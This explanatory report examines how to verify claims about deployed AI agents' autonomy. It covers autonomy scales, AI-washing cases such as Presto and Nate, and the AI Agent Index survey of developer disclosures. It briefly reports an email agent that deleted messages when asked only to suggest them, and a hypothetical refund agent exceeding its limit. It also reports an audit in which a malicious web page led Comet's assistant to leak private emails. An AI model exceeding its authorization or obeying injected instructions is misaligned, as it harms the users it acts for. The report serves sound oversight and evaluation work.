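# Verifying How Much Autonomy Deployed AI Agents Exercise

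## What does it mean to call an AI agent autonomous?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that works towards a goal by using tools to take actions such as running code, editing records or sending messages. Companies that sell or use agents claim that the agents work without people, and also that people and technical limits constrain them. Customers, investors and regulators have reasons to verify these claims, but most of them cannot see inside the systems. Verifying a claim about autonomy first requires a definition of the word, and researchers, companies and public bodies use it to mean several different things.

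### The parts of an agent

An online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, compares the date with the shop's returns policy, issues a refund through the payment system and emails the customer. Each of these steps is a tool call, a single action that the agent takes through software.

An AI agent is built around a large language model, which by itself only produces text. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it instructions, tools, memory and limits, turns its output into tool calls and feeds the results back in. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the result as a loop in which the system plans, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. It does not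 count a system without such a loop as an agent. The harness can also contain approval checkpoints, where the loop halts until a person agrees, so much of what people call an agent's autonomy depends on software outside the model.

The company that builds an agent is its developer, and the company that puts it to use is its deployer. A company that builds an agent for its own staff is both.

The label "agent" is a poor guide to how much a system does alone. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that the research literature has no standard definition and that the leading companies emphasise different things. OpenAI includes independence in its definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its research on how people use agents, Anthropic required only that the system have tools for taking actions.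 The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires only "a degree of autonomy" in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, and reserves the phrase "agentic AI" for systems in which several agents coordinate. Under some of these definitions, the refund agent would still be an agent if a clerk confirmed every action it took.

### Capability, permission, authorization and exercised autonomy

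Suppose the developer's tests show that the agent can correctly settle refund requests of any size. This is its capability, or what it can do under test conditions. The shop has connected it to the payment system with a key that allows refunds of up to £500. This is its permission, or what the software technically allows. The manager's written instructions tell it to refund damaged goods up to £50 and refer everything else to staff. This is its authorization, or what the organisation has agreed that it may do. But a clerk has to confirm each step the agent proposes, even looking up the order. The agent therefore has very low exercised autonomy, which is the extent to which it acts without human direction or intervention in this shop.

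Now the manager switches on auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking each time. The agent's exercised autonomy increases sharply, even though the model is no more capable and both money limits are unchanged.

The gap between £50 and £500 also matters, because an agent that refunds £200 has gone beyond what the shop agreed to, even though no software has failed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a set of tests around this gap. Their opening example is a user who asks an agent to suggest emails she could archive or delete, then finds that it has already archived and deleted some. She lost nothing important, so a test that looked only for harm would have passed the agent. Ordinary software has precise access boundaries, but an agent gets much of its authorization in everyday language, which is ambiguous. An evaluator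 therefore has to reconstruct the boundary before judging whether the agent crossed it. Zhang and colleagues do this by writing a contract for each task, with the user's instruction, the criteria for finishing the job and the actions that fall outside it.

An agent's autonomy is also separate from its access to tools. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use the word "agency" for an agent's capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends heavily on its tools. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) gives designers in regulated industries a separate five-level scale for each. It treats low autonomy as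 an intentional choice in many high-stakes workflows, where it forces a review before the agent acts. A company that says its agent has narrow access therefore hasn't disclosed how often a person is involved.

Of these distinctions, the one between capability and exercised autonomy probably causes the most confusion, because most tests measure capability. The research group METR, for instance, estimates the length of task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human would need. Anthropic points out that this estimate comes from an idealised setting with no human interaction and no real consequences. In actual use, the agent pauses for feedback and people interrupt it.

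### Two scales

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". They sort agents into five levels by the user's role, where the user may be a person or another AI agent. The last column of the table below shows what each level would mean for the refund agent, with a clerk as the user.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | In the shop |
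|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps when called on | The clerk handles the case and has the agent fetch the order or draft the email |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work; the user can edit it or take over at any point | The agent prepares the case; the clerk rewrites parts and takes over awkward ones |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and seeks the user's expertise and preferences | The agent runs the case and asks whether a loyal customer deserves an exception |
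| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs a signature for something consequential | The agent decides on the refund; the clerk clicks yes or no on large ones |
| L5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and use an emergency off switch, and nothing else | The agent pays; the clerk sees a list afterwards |

On this scale, an L1 agent may need human approval before taking any action, while an L4 agent needs it only for consequential actions. The sentence "a human approves the agent's actions" can therefore describe an agent with very little autonomy or a great deal, depending on which actions the company means.

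Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead define autonomy in terms of the system, as its capacity to act without external direction or control. They adapt their scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At A.0, the system can act only as its principal (the person or body it acts for) dictates. At A.1, it performs a single automated task, and at A.2, it performs a range of tasks with the principal ready to take over. At A.3, it does most tasks alone but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4, it does everything alone in certain circumstances, with oversight otherwise, and at A.5, it does everything with no oversight or control.

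The conditions in A.4 suit cars, which may drive themselves on a motorway but not in a village, and they also suit the refund agent fairly well. A shop might let the agent settle claims under £50 alone and send the rest to staff. On the user-role scale, this arrangement is L5 for the small claims and a lower level for the others. However, the driving-style scale is less informative about what the person does in the meantime, which is usually the subject of claims about human oversight.

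The numbered levels do not match across scales either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, treats A.3 as corresponding to L2. At the top, A.5 has no control left, while L5 keeps an off switch. Lassiter and Bent describe two more scales. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for the AI's role at level 2, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for the user's role at level 3. The OECD's scale has four steps, from systems that only recommend to systems with the human "out of the loop". Customers therefore learn very little from a vendor's claim of "level 4 autonomy" unless the vendor names the scale.

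Scales of agent autonomy, like the driving scale they are modeled on, describe a system's design, so showing what happens in practice takes separate evidence. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard for cars, assigns levels by the role each party should play under the design, "not necessarily" by what the party does. A driver who stops watching the road during adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. By the same reasoning, a clerk who clicks yes two hundred times an hour without reading is still an approver, and the agent is still at L4, even though in practice only the agent decides anything. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping among the open problems of that level.

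### Why autonomy belongs to a deployment

Under the car standard, a car with several features can also sit at several levels, because the level depends on which feature is engaged at the time. Software products are similar. Staufer and colleagues place ordinary chat at L1 and the "deep research" mode of the same kind of product at L3 to L5. They place ChatGPT Agent, which can browse and act on websites, at L2 to L4. Firms use Breeze, a tool from the business-software company HubSpot, to build their own agents. It is rated L1 to L3 while someone is designing an agent and L5 once that agent runs on automatic triggers. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. The autonomy of a Breeze agent therefore depends partly on choices that HubSpot's customers make.

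Anthropic concludes that the autonomy an agent exercises depends on the model, the user and the product together, so it is not a fixed property of any model. For example, two shops could buy the same refund agent. One keeps the approval screen on and has an experienced clerk who rejects bad refunds, while the other turns the screen off. An inspector who examined only the model, or even the agent as shipped, would find no difference between the two shops. The first shop's oversight may also weaken over time. Anthropic's usage data suggest that people let its coding agent run without approval more often as they gain experience with it, and a clerk whose workload doubles may start approving refunds without reading them, even if the software stays the same.

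This also limits what a developer can know. Anthropic sees the tool calls that its models make for business customers, but it warns that an agent that looks autonomous from those calls may have a human reviewer at a later step that Anthropic cannot see. The shop knows about its own reviewer but cannot inspect the model. An outsider normally knows less than either.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy directly through what they call assisted evaluation. An agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, the testers run the tasks again with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level, and an agent that passes alone is L5. This improves on a score alone because it records what kind of help the agent needed. But it seems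 to fit poorly with their definition of autonomy. A refund agent that could pass alone would be rated L5 even if its designers had made it wait for approval of every payment. The procedure measures how much human help an agent needs, which is close to capability, but a particular business may give it more or less help than that. Feng and colleagues also propose that third parties issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may run. A certificate would need renewing whenever the agent was given new tools or moved to a new setting, since either can change how it behaves.

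### Two ways of being wrong

A company can overstate autonomy to sell a product. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) gives the example of a vendor that advertises a service as fully autonomous even though it has people in the loop. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the US Federal Trade Commission accused Air AI, a seller of business coaching and support services, of deceptive marketing, including the claim that its AI tool could operate autonomously and spare buyers from hiring employees.

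A company can also overstate its safeguards to reassure people. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title term for language that presents a system as favorably as possible by mentioning a "human in the loop" without saying what the human does. They see a legal incentive for this in Europe, where some data-protection rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can avoid them by giving a human a nominal role. In *Agent Washing*, Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and Rodel, lawyers who advise companies on what they tell investors, group this error with its opposite: a firm may exaggerate what its agents do alone, or present its use of agents as more mature, controlled and predictable than it is.

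Evidence against the claim that an agent works without people often supports the claim that people check its work, and vice versa, but both claims can be false. If 95% of refunds go out with no human action, the shop's claim of automation looks sound and its promise of human review looks doubtful. But if a clerk has to click on every refund and never reads any, the agent still needs a person to issue refunds, even though nobody checks them.

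Claims about autonomy are the easier of the two to test, at least when they are specific. Chandrasekhar and colleagues note that anyone can check "handles onboarding" against the system's actual functions, failure rates and human involvement, whereas "assists with analysis" is too vague to check. For the refund agent, the useful figure is the share of all requests, counted from arrival to settlement, that no person worked on. The count has to include requests the agent passed to staff, refunds that somebody corrected the next day, and any work by the developer's own contractors. Withdrawing the people for a trial period would be a stricter test. Capability tests can disprove a claim of autonomy but can't confirm it. An agent that fails half its cases when alone cannot be doing the whole job unaided, but a high score does not show that the shop lets it work alone. Similarly, a log that records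 one undisclosed human step refutes "no people involved", but a log with no human in it proves little if people work somewhere the log does not cover.

The existence of an approval screen is weak evidence of an effective safeguard. Wilson and colleagues would have an investigator establish who is involved and where, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention has any meaningful effect. The last point is the hardest to settle, because a clerk who rejects one refund in a thousand may be inattentive or may be supervising a very good agent. The rejection rate alone can't distinguish the two, but an investigator can add some plainly wrong refunds to the queue and see whether the clerk rejects them. Technical limits also need testing. A tester can have the agent attempt a £600 refund and see whether the payment system refuses it, or press stop halfway through a batch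 and count the payments that still go out.

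## Which products sold as autonomous turned out to depend on people?

Companies seldom publish how much work people do behind products sold as autonomous. In the United States, some of these figures have come out because regulators and prosecutors accused companies of deceiving investors or customers about their AI, a practice lawyers call AI washing. The two most detailed cases concern Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company, and Nate, a shopping app. Both companies' products are older than most of today's AI agents, but the companies made the same claim, that software now did a whole job that people used to do.

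### Presto and the meaning of "non-intervention"

Presto Voice used speech recognition to take orders at drive-thru restaurants. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes the product's history. The order settled a case brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. Presto Voice came in three versions, and people did a different share of the work in each.

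From November 2021 to September 2022, every unit Presto had in commercial use was at its largest customer's restaurants and ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto. Presto's executives knew that people supported this system to some extent, but they did not know in detail how much. In September 2022, Presto began installing its own technology for other customers. Software turned the driver's speech into text, workers in countries such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order, and software converted the confirmation into audio. The system could not process an order without these workers. In June 2023, Presto began a pilot of a more advanced version that could enter some orders itself, but people still entered about 70% of the pilot's orders through at least December 2023.

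In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed to investors that its product eliminated human order taking. It also reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants and, in January 2023, "non-intervention" rates consistently above 95%. Presto used the two terms interchangeably, and for both it counted only help from restaurant staff as human intervention. So an order that a worker in the Philippines had typed in from start to finish still counted as automated.

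To see how much depends on the definition, suppose 100 cars pass through a drive-thru and restaurant staff step in on five of the orders. That number is an assumption chosen to match Presto's claim, while the shares for off-site workers come from the SEC's findings.

| Orders that count as automated | Presto's first own version | Version piloted from June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Those on which no restaurant staff stepped in | 95% | 95% |
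| Those that no off-site worker entered | 0% | about 30% |
| Those that nobody entered or stepped in on | 0% | about 25% to 30% |

The last figure is a range because the five orders could fall in either group. If off-site workers entered all five, 30 orders remain that nobody touched. If the software entered all five, 25 remain.

The rate also depends on what counts as an intervention. Presto eventually disclosed that its off-site workers reviewed, validated and corrected orders as well as entering them. If a worker watched the software enter 30 of 100 orders and changed none of them, then 30% of orders had no human entry or correction, even though a worker was watching. The SEC gave a figure only for entry, so 30% is best read as an upper limit on the share of orders that the pilot version handled with no human involvement.

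A figure can also mislead when it covers only one version of a product. The first figure that Presto published for its off-site workers made Presto Voice sound more automated than it was. On 17 November 2023, Presto disclosed that over 70% of orders needed a human agent. Four weeks later it explained that the 70% came from the few pilot locations, and that people were involved in all orders at the large majority of locations, which still had the first version. If one location in ten had been running the pilot, and all were equally busy, people would have entered 97 of every 100 orders.

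In December 2023, Presto also disclosed that its non-intervention rate, which still counted only interventions by restaurant staff, averaged 85% across the restaurants that used its own technology and reached 95% only at certain locations. Presto had claimed more than 95% 11 months earlier, so the later average does not prove that the earlier number was wrong. But while all its units ran on Hi Auto's technology, Presto published rates from Hi Auto that it had not verified.

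The SEC also obtained messages in which Presto's executives discussed the problem. In October 2022, one told colleagues not to talk to customers about an automation rate "because it infers no supervision which isn't true". In January 2023, another objected that Presto was advertising accuracy above 95% "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". This was a slight exaggeration, because software did transcribe the speech. But at the time, people entered every order in Presto's own version.

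Presto agreed to a cease-and-desist order without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2025) imposed no civil penalty, citing the company's cooperation and the changes it had made.

### Nate and the hidden automation rate

Nate's app offered to complete a purchase on any shopping site after a single tap, choosing the size, filling in the billing and delivery details and confirming the order. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to the office's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Saniger told investors that the app could make these purchases "without human intervention" except in certain edge cases. Prosecutors allege that its actual automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine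 call centre made the purchases by hand.

Unlike Presto, Nate allegedly tracked its actual automation rate internally. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to an "automation rate dashboard," told employees to keep the rate secret, and called the data a trade secret. If that is right, neither investors nor most of Nate's staff could have corrected the company's claim.

The figures investors received would not have helped them much in judging how much Nate had automated. Saniger claimed a "success" rate of 93% to 97%, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's summary of the charges and the SEC's parallel civil complaint. If success means that the customer's purchase went through, a call centre can achieve that rate without automation. The government also alleges that Nate gave priority to investors' orders. If so, an investor who tried the app would have seen unusually good service without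 learning whether people or software were providing it.

Prosecutors also allege that Nate built bots in the autumn of 2021 to handle some of the holiday shopping, although Saniger had told investors that the company did not use bots. The bots would have automated these purchases, but without the AI that investors had paid for. A claim that no person is involved and a claim that AI does the work therefore need separate evidence.

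No court has ruled on any of this. The latest public step in the criminal case came in December 2025, when Saniger pleaded not guilty and was released on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025).

### Agents that allegedly could not do the job

Because people did the work, Nate and Presto delivered what customers ordered at least much of the time. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged a different failure in its August 2025 case against Air AI, a coaching company that also sold a "conversational AI" for sales and customer-service calls. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), Air AI advertised that the agent could hold phone calls of up to 40 minutes, act autonomously across more than 5,000 applications and do "the entire job of a full time agent"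 with no management. The law firm DLA Piper thought the case might be the first consumer-protection case about the marketing of agentic AI, or about claims that AI can replace employees.

The FTC alleged that some buyers never received the agent, and that it often could not place calls, schedule appointments or record an email address. One buyer spent months trying to build an agent that could answer questions about a few house floor plans. The agent read aloud parts of the script it was not meant to say, hung up on people moments after they answered, and made up answers to questions he had not covered. This product also depended on people, in this case its customers, who had to write an answer in advance for every question a caller might ask, even though they had paid to avoid such work.

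On 24 March 2026 the FTC asked the court to approve a settlement that all the defendants had accepted (*Unopposed Motion to Enter Into Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction*, 2026). The proposed order would ban Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities. It includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend all but $50,000 because the defendants could not pay the full amount. Most of the case concerned promises about earnings and refunds, and no judge or jury examined what the agent could do alone.

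A similar FTC case ended in January 2026, when Growth Cave, which sold business opportunities and credit repair, settled. According to Everything-PR, the FTC had alleged, among other things, that the company misrepresented its "AI software", which was supposed to automate nearly all the work of setting up an online course. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes a criminal case against executives of the AI company iLearningEngines. Prosecutors allege that the company invented customers and at least 90% of its reported revenue, so the case is not really about autonomy.

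The 2026 dispute most relevant to agents has produced no findings yet. Delve sold agents that were supposed to connect to a client's systems and gather the evidence for a security audit. In March, an anonymous account accused it of fabricating evidence of tests and misleading hundreds of clients, according to Channel Insider's *Delve Compliance Scandal Exposes AI Vendor Risk Gaps*. Delve stopped its product demonstrations while it investigated. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error, and that a class action followed. Audit reports share a lot of standard wording, so the repeated error shows only that the reports came from a template. Finding out whether the agents collected any evidence would require comparing the evidence in each report with the records of the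 client's own systems.

### When human help is a stage of development

Companies in Presto's position can reasonably argue that people who catch a new system's mistakes protect customers while the developer improves it. Operators of driverless cars keep remote staff for similar reasons. Presto said in October 2023 that its off-site workers were there to ensure the accuracy it wanted, and its internal messages from early 2022 show that it planned from the start to launch with them. The share of orders that people entered then fell from 100% in the first version to about 70% in the pilot. That looks like progress, but Presto chose the pilot locations, which may have been easier.

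The defence works when the company describes the product as it runs today. In *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, the lawyer Fleischaker (2026) advises companies to distinguish plans from current capabilities, because a claim in the present tense needs evidence about the present. Presto wrote that its product eliminated human order taking when its own system could not complete a single order without a person. It could have told investors that it aimed to eliminate human order taking and that, for now, people entered every order. After the disclosures of December 2023, Presto relied on its workers as heavily as before, but investors could take that reliance into account.

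Nate's case would depend on the same point. Prosecutors accept that Saniger acquired AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, so some real development took place. And a company that says people handle edge cases has admitted to some human help. But if the automation rate was effectively zero, people handled virtually every case.

Who relies on the claim also matters. A restaurant that pays for accurate orders may not care who types them in, but an investor does, because a company that needs a worker for each order has labour costs that rise as it grows. Nate's customers had a privacy interest, because anyone who completed their purchases by hand presumably handled their billing details and addresses. A shop that uses a refund agent may welcome having the vendor's clerks check every payment during the first months, as long as the shop knows about the clerks and the vendor does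 not report their work as the agent's.

### What deception law can and cannot prove

The main strength of these cases is that investigators had access to evidence customers lack. Someone ordering at a drive-thru hears a synthetic voice whether software or a person entered the order. Investigators could read executives' messages to each other, establish which version ran at which locations, and compare both with dated statements to investors. They could also ask readers how they had understood those statements. One stock analyst's answer supported the SEC's account. Until November 2023, the analyst had taken "non-intervention" to mean that no human of any kind had stepped in. An investigation can also lead a company to publish figures before it ends. Presto published its real rates only after it learned that the SEC was looking into its disclosures.

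The securities-fraud provision that the SEC applied to Presto required only negligence, whereas prosecutors will have to show that Saniger meant to deceive. *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, points out that the two cases share many facts, yet Presto faced only the SEC and far milder consequences. The alleged efforts to hide the dashboard may explain part of the difference.

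Enforcement took years in both cases. Presto made its first misleading statements in November 2021, and the SEC's order came more than three years later, after Nasdaq had already delisted the company. The news site The Information reported in 2022 that people handled between 60% and 100% of Nate's transactions, according to TechYes' *Tech CEO charged for faking AI with human labor*, and prosecutors brought charges in 2025. A customer deciding whether to buy an agent this month can't wait that long, and the product will probably have changed by then.

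A legal claim also requires a statement specific enough to be false or misleading. "Eliminates human order taking" is specific enough, and so is a percentage if investigators can find out what the company counted. The SEC's findings came from a settlement and bind only Presto, and no court has decided what an "automation rate" has to include.

The cases also don't show how common the problem is. Forkast counted 14 FTC actions over AI claims by mid-2026, all about marketing rather than how an AI system behaved. Agencies tend to pursue cases with large losses, explicit claims and good records. A company that advertises 80% automation and achieves 60% is much less likely to attract them than one that achieves zero, so Presto and Nate may not be typical. A company that publishes no automation rate faces little risk under these laws, even if people do most of its agent's work, unless another rule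 requires it to report.

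## What do developers disclose about their agents?

A customer who wants to know how an agent works usually has to start with what its developer chooses to publish, such as product pages, help articles, terms of service and safety reports. The AI Agent Index, a project by researchers at several universities, has surveyed this material twice. Both surveys found that developers disclose much more about what their agents can do than about safety testing.

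### How the researchers built the Index

The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 systems available at the end of 2024, with 33 fields of information on each. The researchers found public documentation for 47 systems and released code for 33, but a safety policy for only 13, information about the developer's own safety evaluations for 5, and information about external safety evaluations for 6.

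For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues examined fewer products in more depth. They used AI models with web search to help draw up a list of 95 candidates and kept 30. To qualify, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools, change things on a computer and operate at L2 or above on the user-role scale. It also had to be prominent, which could mean 10,000 online searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to certain industry or safety initiatives. Finally, the public had to be able to use it for general purposes without programming. This excluded agents that only write code or analyse contracts, and agents that companies keep for their own staff.

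Of the 30 products, 12 are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. Five are browser agents, which operate websites or a device's screen for the user. The other 13 are enterprise platforms, where businesses build and run their own agents.

The Index covers 30 products with 45 fields each, or 1,350 fields in total. Seven of the researchers filled them in, each taking certain fields across all the agents so that the same person judged each question every time. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion. An entry of "none" means the team confirmed something was absent, while "none found" means only that they found no public information about it.

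On 12 December 2025, the team sent each developer its draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January 2026. About 23% responded, but only four developers sent substantive comments. Developers can still submit corrections through the project's website.

### What developers leave out

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Most of these gaps concerned safety, where 135 of the 240 fields were empty, compared with 92 of the other 1,110.

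| Type of product | Number | Usual autonomy level | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | L1 to L3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | L4 to L5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | L1 to L2 during design, L3 to L5 once running | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The chat products have the lowest autonomy and the fewest gaps, but this doesn't show that greater autonomy leads to poorer documentation. There are only five browser agents, and the chat group includes several products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which publish more about safety than most companies. The levels are also approximate. Claude Code is in the chat group but reaches L4 when the user turns on auto-approve. For enterprise platforms, the researchers rated the most capable agent a customer could readily set up, so many of the agents businesses run may be less autonomous.

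The largest gap is in testing. In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a system and what safeguards the system has. Most system cards cover a model, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and harness, so testing the model alone can miss failures of the agent. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high. For Claude Code, they relied on the card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that the product runs on, because it has a section on the misuse of agents. Elsewhere in the paper, they count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having dedicated cards.

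The developers of 25 of the 30 products had published no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. Nine products had published scores on capability benchmarks. Certificates for general standards were much more common, and only five products had none documented. But a certificate such as SOC 2, which covers how a company protects data, doesn't show whether the company's agent asks before spending money.

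Developers also publish little about how agents identify themselves. For 21 of the 30 products, the researchers found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six products present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically.

Information about control is better but uneven. Developers document a way to pause or stop 20 of the products, and 10 products show users a detailed record of the agent's actions. However, none of the Index's 45 fields records how much work the developer's own staff or contractors do. Nate, the shopping app whose founder allegedly hid a call centre from investors, could have had a complete entry without disclosing the call centre's workers. The Index's autonomy levels describe the user's role, so they would not reveal hidden labour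 either.

### Comet and Breeze

The Index's case studies include Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity with an assistant that can act on websites, and HubSpot's Breeze. Both can operate at L5, and the researchers found no published safety results for either.

Staufer and colleagues rated Comet L4 to L5 because it carries on without the user once it has started a task. According to the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry, the researcher who rated it had never seen it ask for approval, and so could not choose between the two levels. But Perplexity had already announced a November 2025 update that let users require explicit permission before the assistant logged in or completed a purchase, according to *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, an article from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI). If the feature worked, Comet was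 at L4 for those actions. A trial purchase could have tested whether it did, but the Index's method did not include experiments.

HubSpot's Breeze agents mostly work with a company's own databases and tools, which limits the harm they can do outside the company, whereas Comet has to read web pages written by strangers. HubSpot's public assurances concern compliance more than the agents' behaviour. HubSpot reports that a security firm, PacketLabs, carried out a penetration test (an attempt to break into a system), but it gives no method or results. In April 2026, HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* page listed 14 agents and named the same three security and risk frameworks for each, including both an agent that summarises phone calls and one that answers customers. The page gave no autonomy levels or test results.

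Businesses that use agents want more than this. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners asked for an "agent card" that would state who owns an agent, which tools it connects to and how autonomous it is. They also wanted evidence of "least privilege", meaning that the agent has no more access than its job requires.

HubSpot's advertising puts more emphasis on independence. *Présentation des produits Spotlight* (2025), a French press release, contrasts Breeze with most AI tools, which it says need constant supervision. This contrast fits poorly with Breeze's default approval setting.

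### Why builder platforms leave safeguards to their customers

HubSpot is typical of companies that sell tools for building agents. Staufer and colleagues found that Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer safeguards as optional modules and publish little about built-in protection. The developers of seven of the 13 enterprise products describe how customers can set up safeguards but do not document any sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment.

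Some of this is reasonable, because a platform's developer can't know in advance which tools a customer will connect, what will trigger the agent or what the business allows. If a shop builds its refund agent on such a platform, only the shop knows that refunds above £50 should go to staff, so the shop has to set that limit. But the shop can't inspect the underlying model, which often comes from a third company. Salesforce calls its arrangement with customers "shared responsibility".

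But this argument doesn't cover everything that platforms leave out. The platform's developer built the approval screen, the stop button and the default settings, and it could test them on a few typical agents and publish the results. Customers can change the settings afterwards, which would limit what the results could prove, but they would at least learn whether the controls work when switched on.

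Defaults matter because many customers probably keep them. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, a 2026 assessment by the security company Adversa AI, found that the controls that would contain an agent are often switched off by default, optional or available only at extra cost. Breeze's default approvals are an exception. The assessment also found no public evidence for 83% of the defences that vendors claimed. Adversa has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but this lack of public evidence is consistent with the Index.

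### What a survey of documents can miss

Staufer and colleagues read documents, watched demonstrations and opened accounts where they could, but did not test how the agents behaved. Their review therefore does not establish how well an approval step works, whether or not it is documented.

"None found" may mean that testing took place but had not been made public, as with Comet. The researchers found no third-party testing for it, but Perplexity had commissioned some before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit from April 2025, in which the security firm showed that a malicious web page could make the assistant leak a user's private emails. Perplexity's security lead said the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. Trail of Bits published its account in February 2026, seven weeks after the date the Index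 describes. Until then, customers could not have told whether anyone outside Perplexity had tested Comet.

A University of Cambridge press article about the Index, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, therefore goes too far in describing developers as withholding evidence of their safety practices. Some may have unpublished results, as Perplexity did, while others may never have run the tests. The Index cannot be used to distinguish these cases, and the correction process did little to clarify them because only four developers commented in substance.

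The survey can also make disclosure look better than it is. The average completed field contains 14 words, and a field can count as complete without giving any measurements. Casper and colleagues did not score companies, partly because they worried that developers might game an index by publishing selective or perfunctory information. The two editions cannot show whether disclosure is improving, because the second concentrated on prominent products and dropped most academic projects. In the first edition, five of 67 systems had public information on internal safety evaluations; in the second, five of 30 had published internal results.

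Some of the indexed developers have since published more. Perplexity's audit is the most informative addition because it describes specific failures. Salesforce says the latest edition of its report on trusted AI gives more detail on testing and on the safeguards in Agentforce, its agent platform, and includes case studies of how the company applies its principles. This may help customers understand Salesforce's process, but a description of a process is weaker evidence than results for a particular agent.

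Outsiders can produce such results. G2's *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent*, a page from a software review marketplace, reports that HubSpot's customer-service agent passed an average of 18.5 out of 50 standard tasks. Separately, G2 rated the agent's responses at 83% for accuracy and 69% for compliance with policy. G2 scores missing tasks as zero, so the pass rate may understate what the agent can do. The rate also measures success on G2's tasks, not how often businesses let the agent work alone. But it gives buyers a measure of the agent's performance, which HubSpot's list of frameworks does not.

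### What users managed to do

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) compared the advertising of agents with what happened when ordinary people used them. It first examined the marketing of 102 products sold or described as agents, and sorted the advertised uses into three overlapping groups: operating other software, creating things such as slides or websites, and finding or analysing information. Ninety-eight products were advertised for finding or analysing information, and 36 for operating other software. The sample included the recommendation features of Netflix and Spotify, which suggests that companies and directories use the word "agent" loosely.

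The researchers then watched 31 people use two products, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, over video calls. All were new to agents, though most used chatbots often. Each person did two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

Most participants completed the tasks reasonably well and liked the products. Average scores on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from 69.8 out of 100 for Operator to 90.6 for Manus, both on the slides task. But the researchers had chosen tasks they knew were simple and feasible, and 14 of the 31 participants still ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot.

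Some of these errors left people with unexpected work. When Operator prompted one participant to take over and sign in to Google Slides, the participant thought they had to make the slides themselves, and complained that "you're throwing the job back at me". At other times Operator froze without an error message. Many users did not realise it had failed, and some blamed their computer or their own mistakes. These users were nominally supervising the agent but could not tell when they needed to step in. Others wanted a pause or stop button, or could not follow the agent's long logs of its actions.

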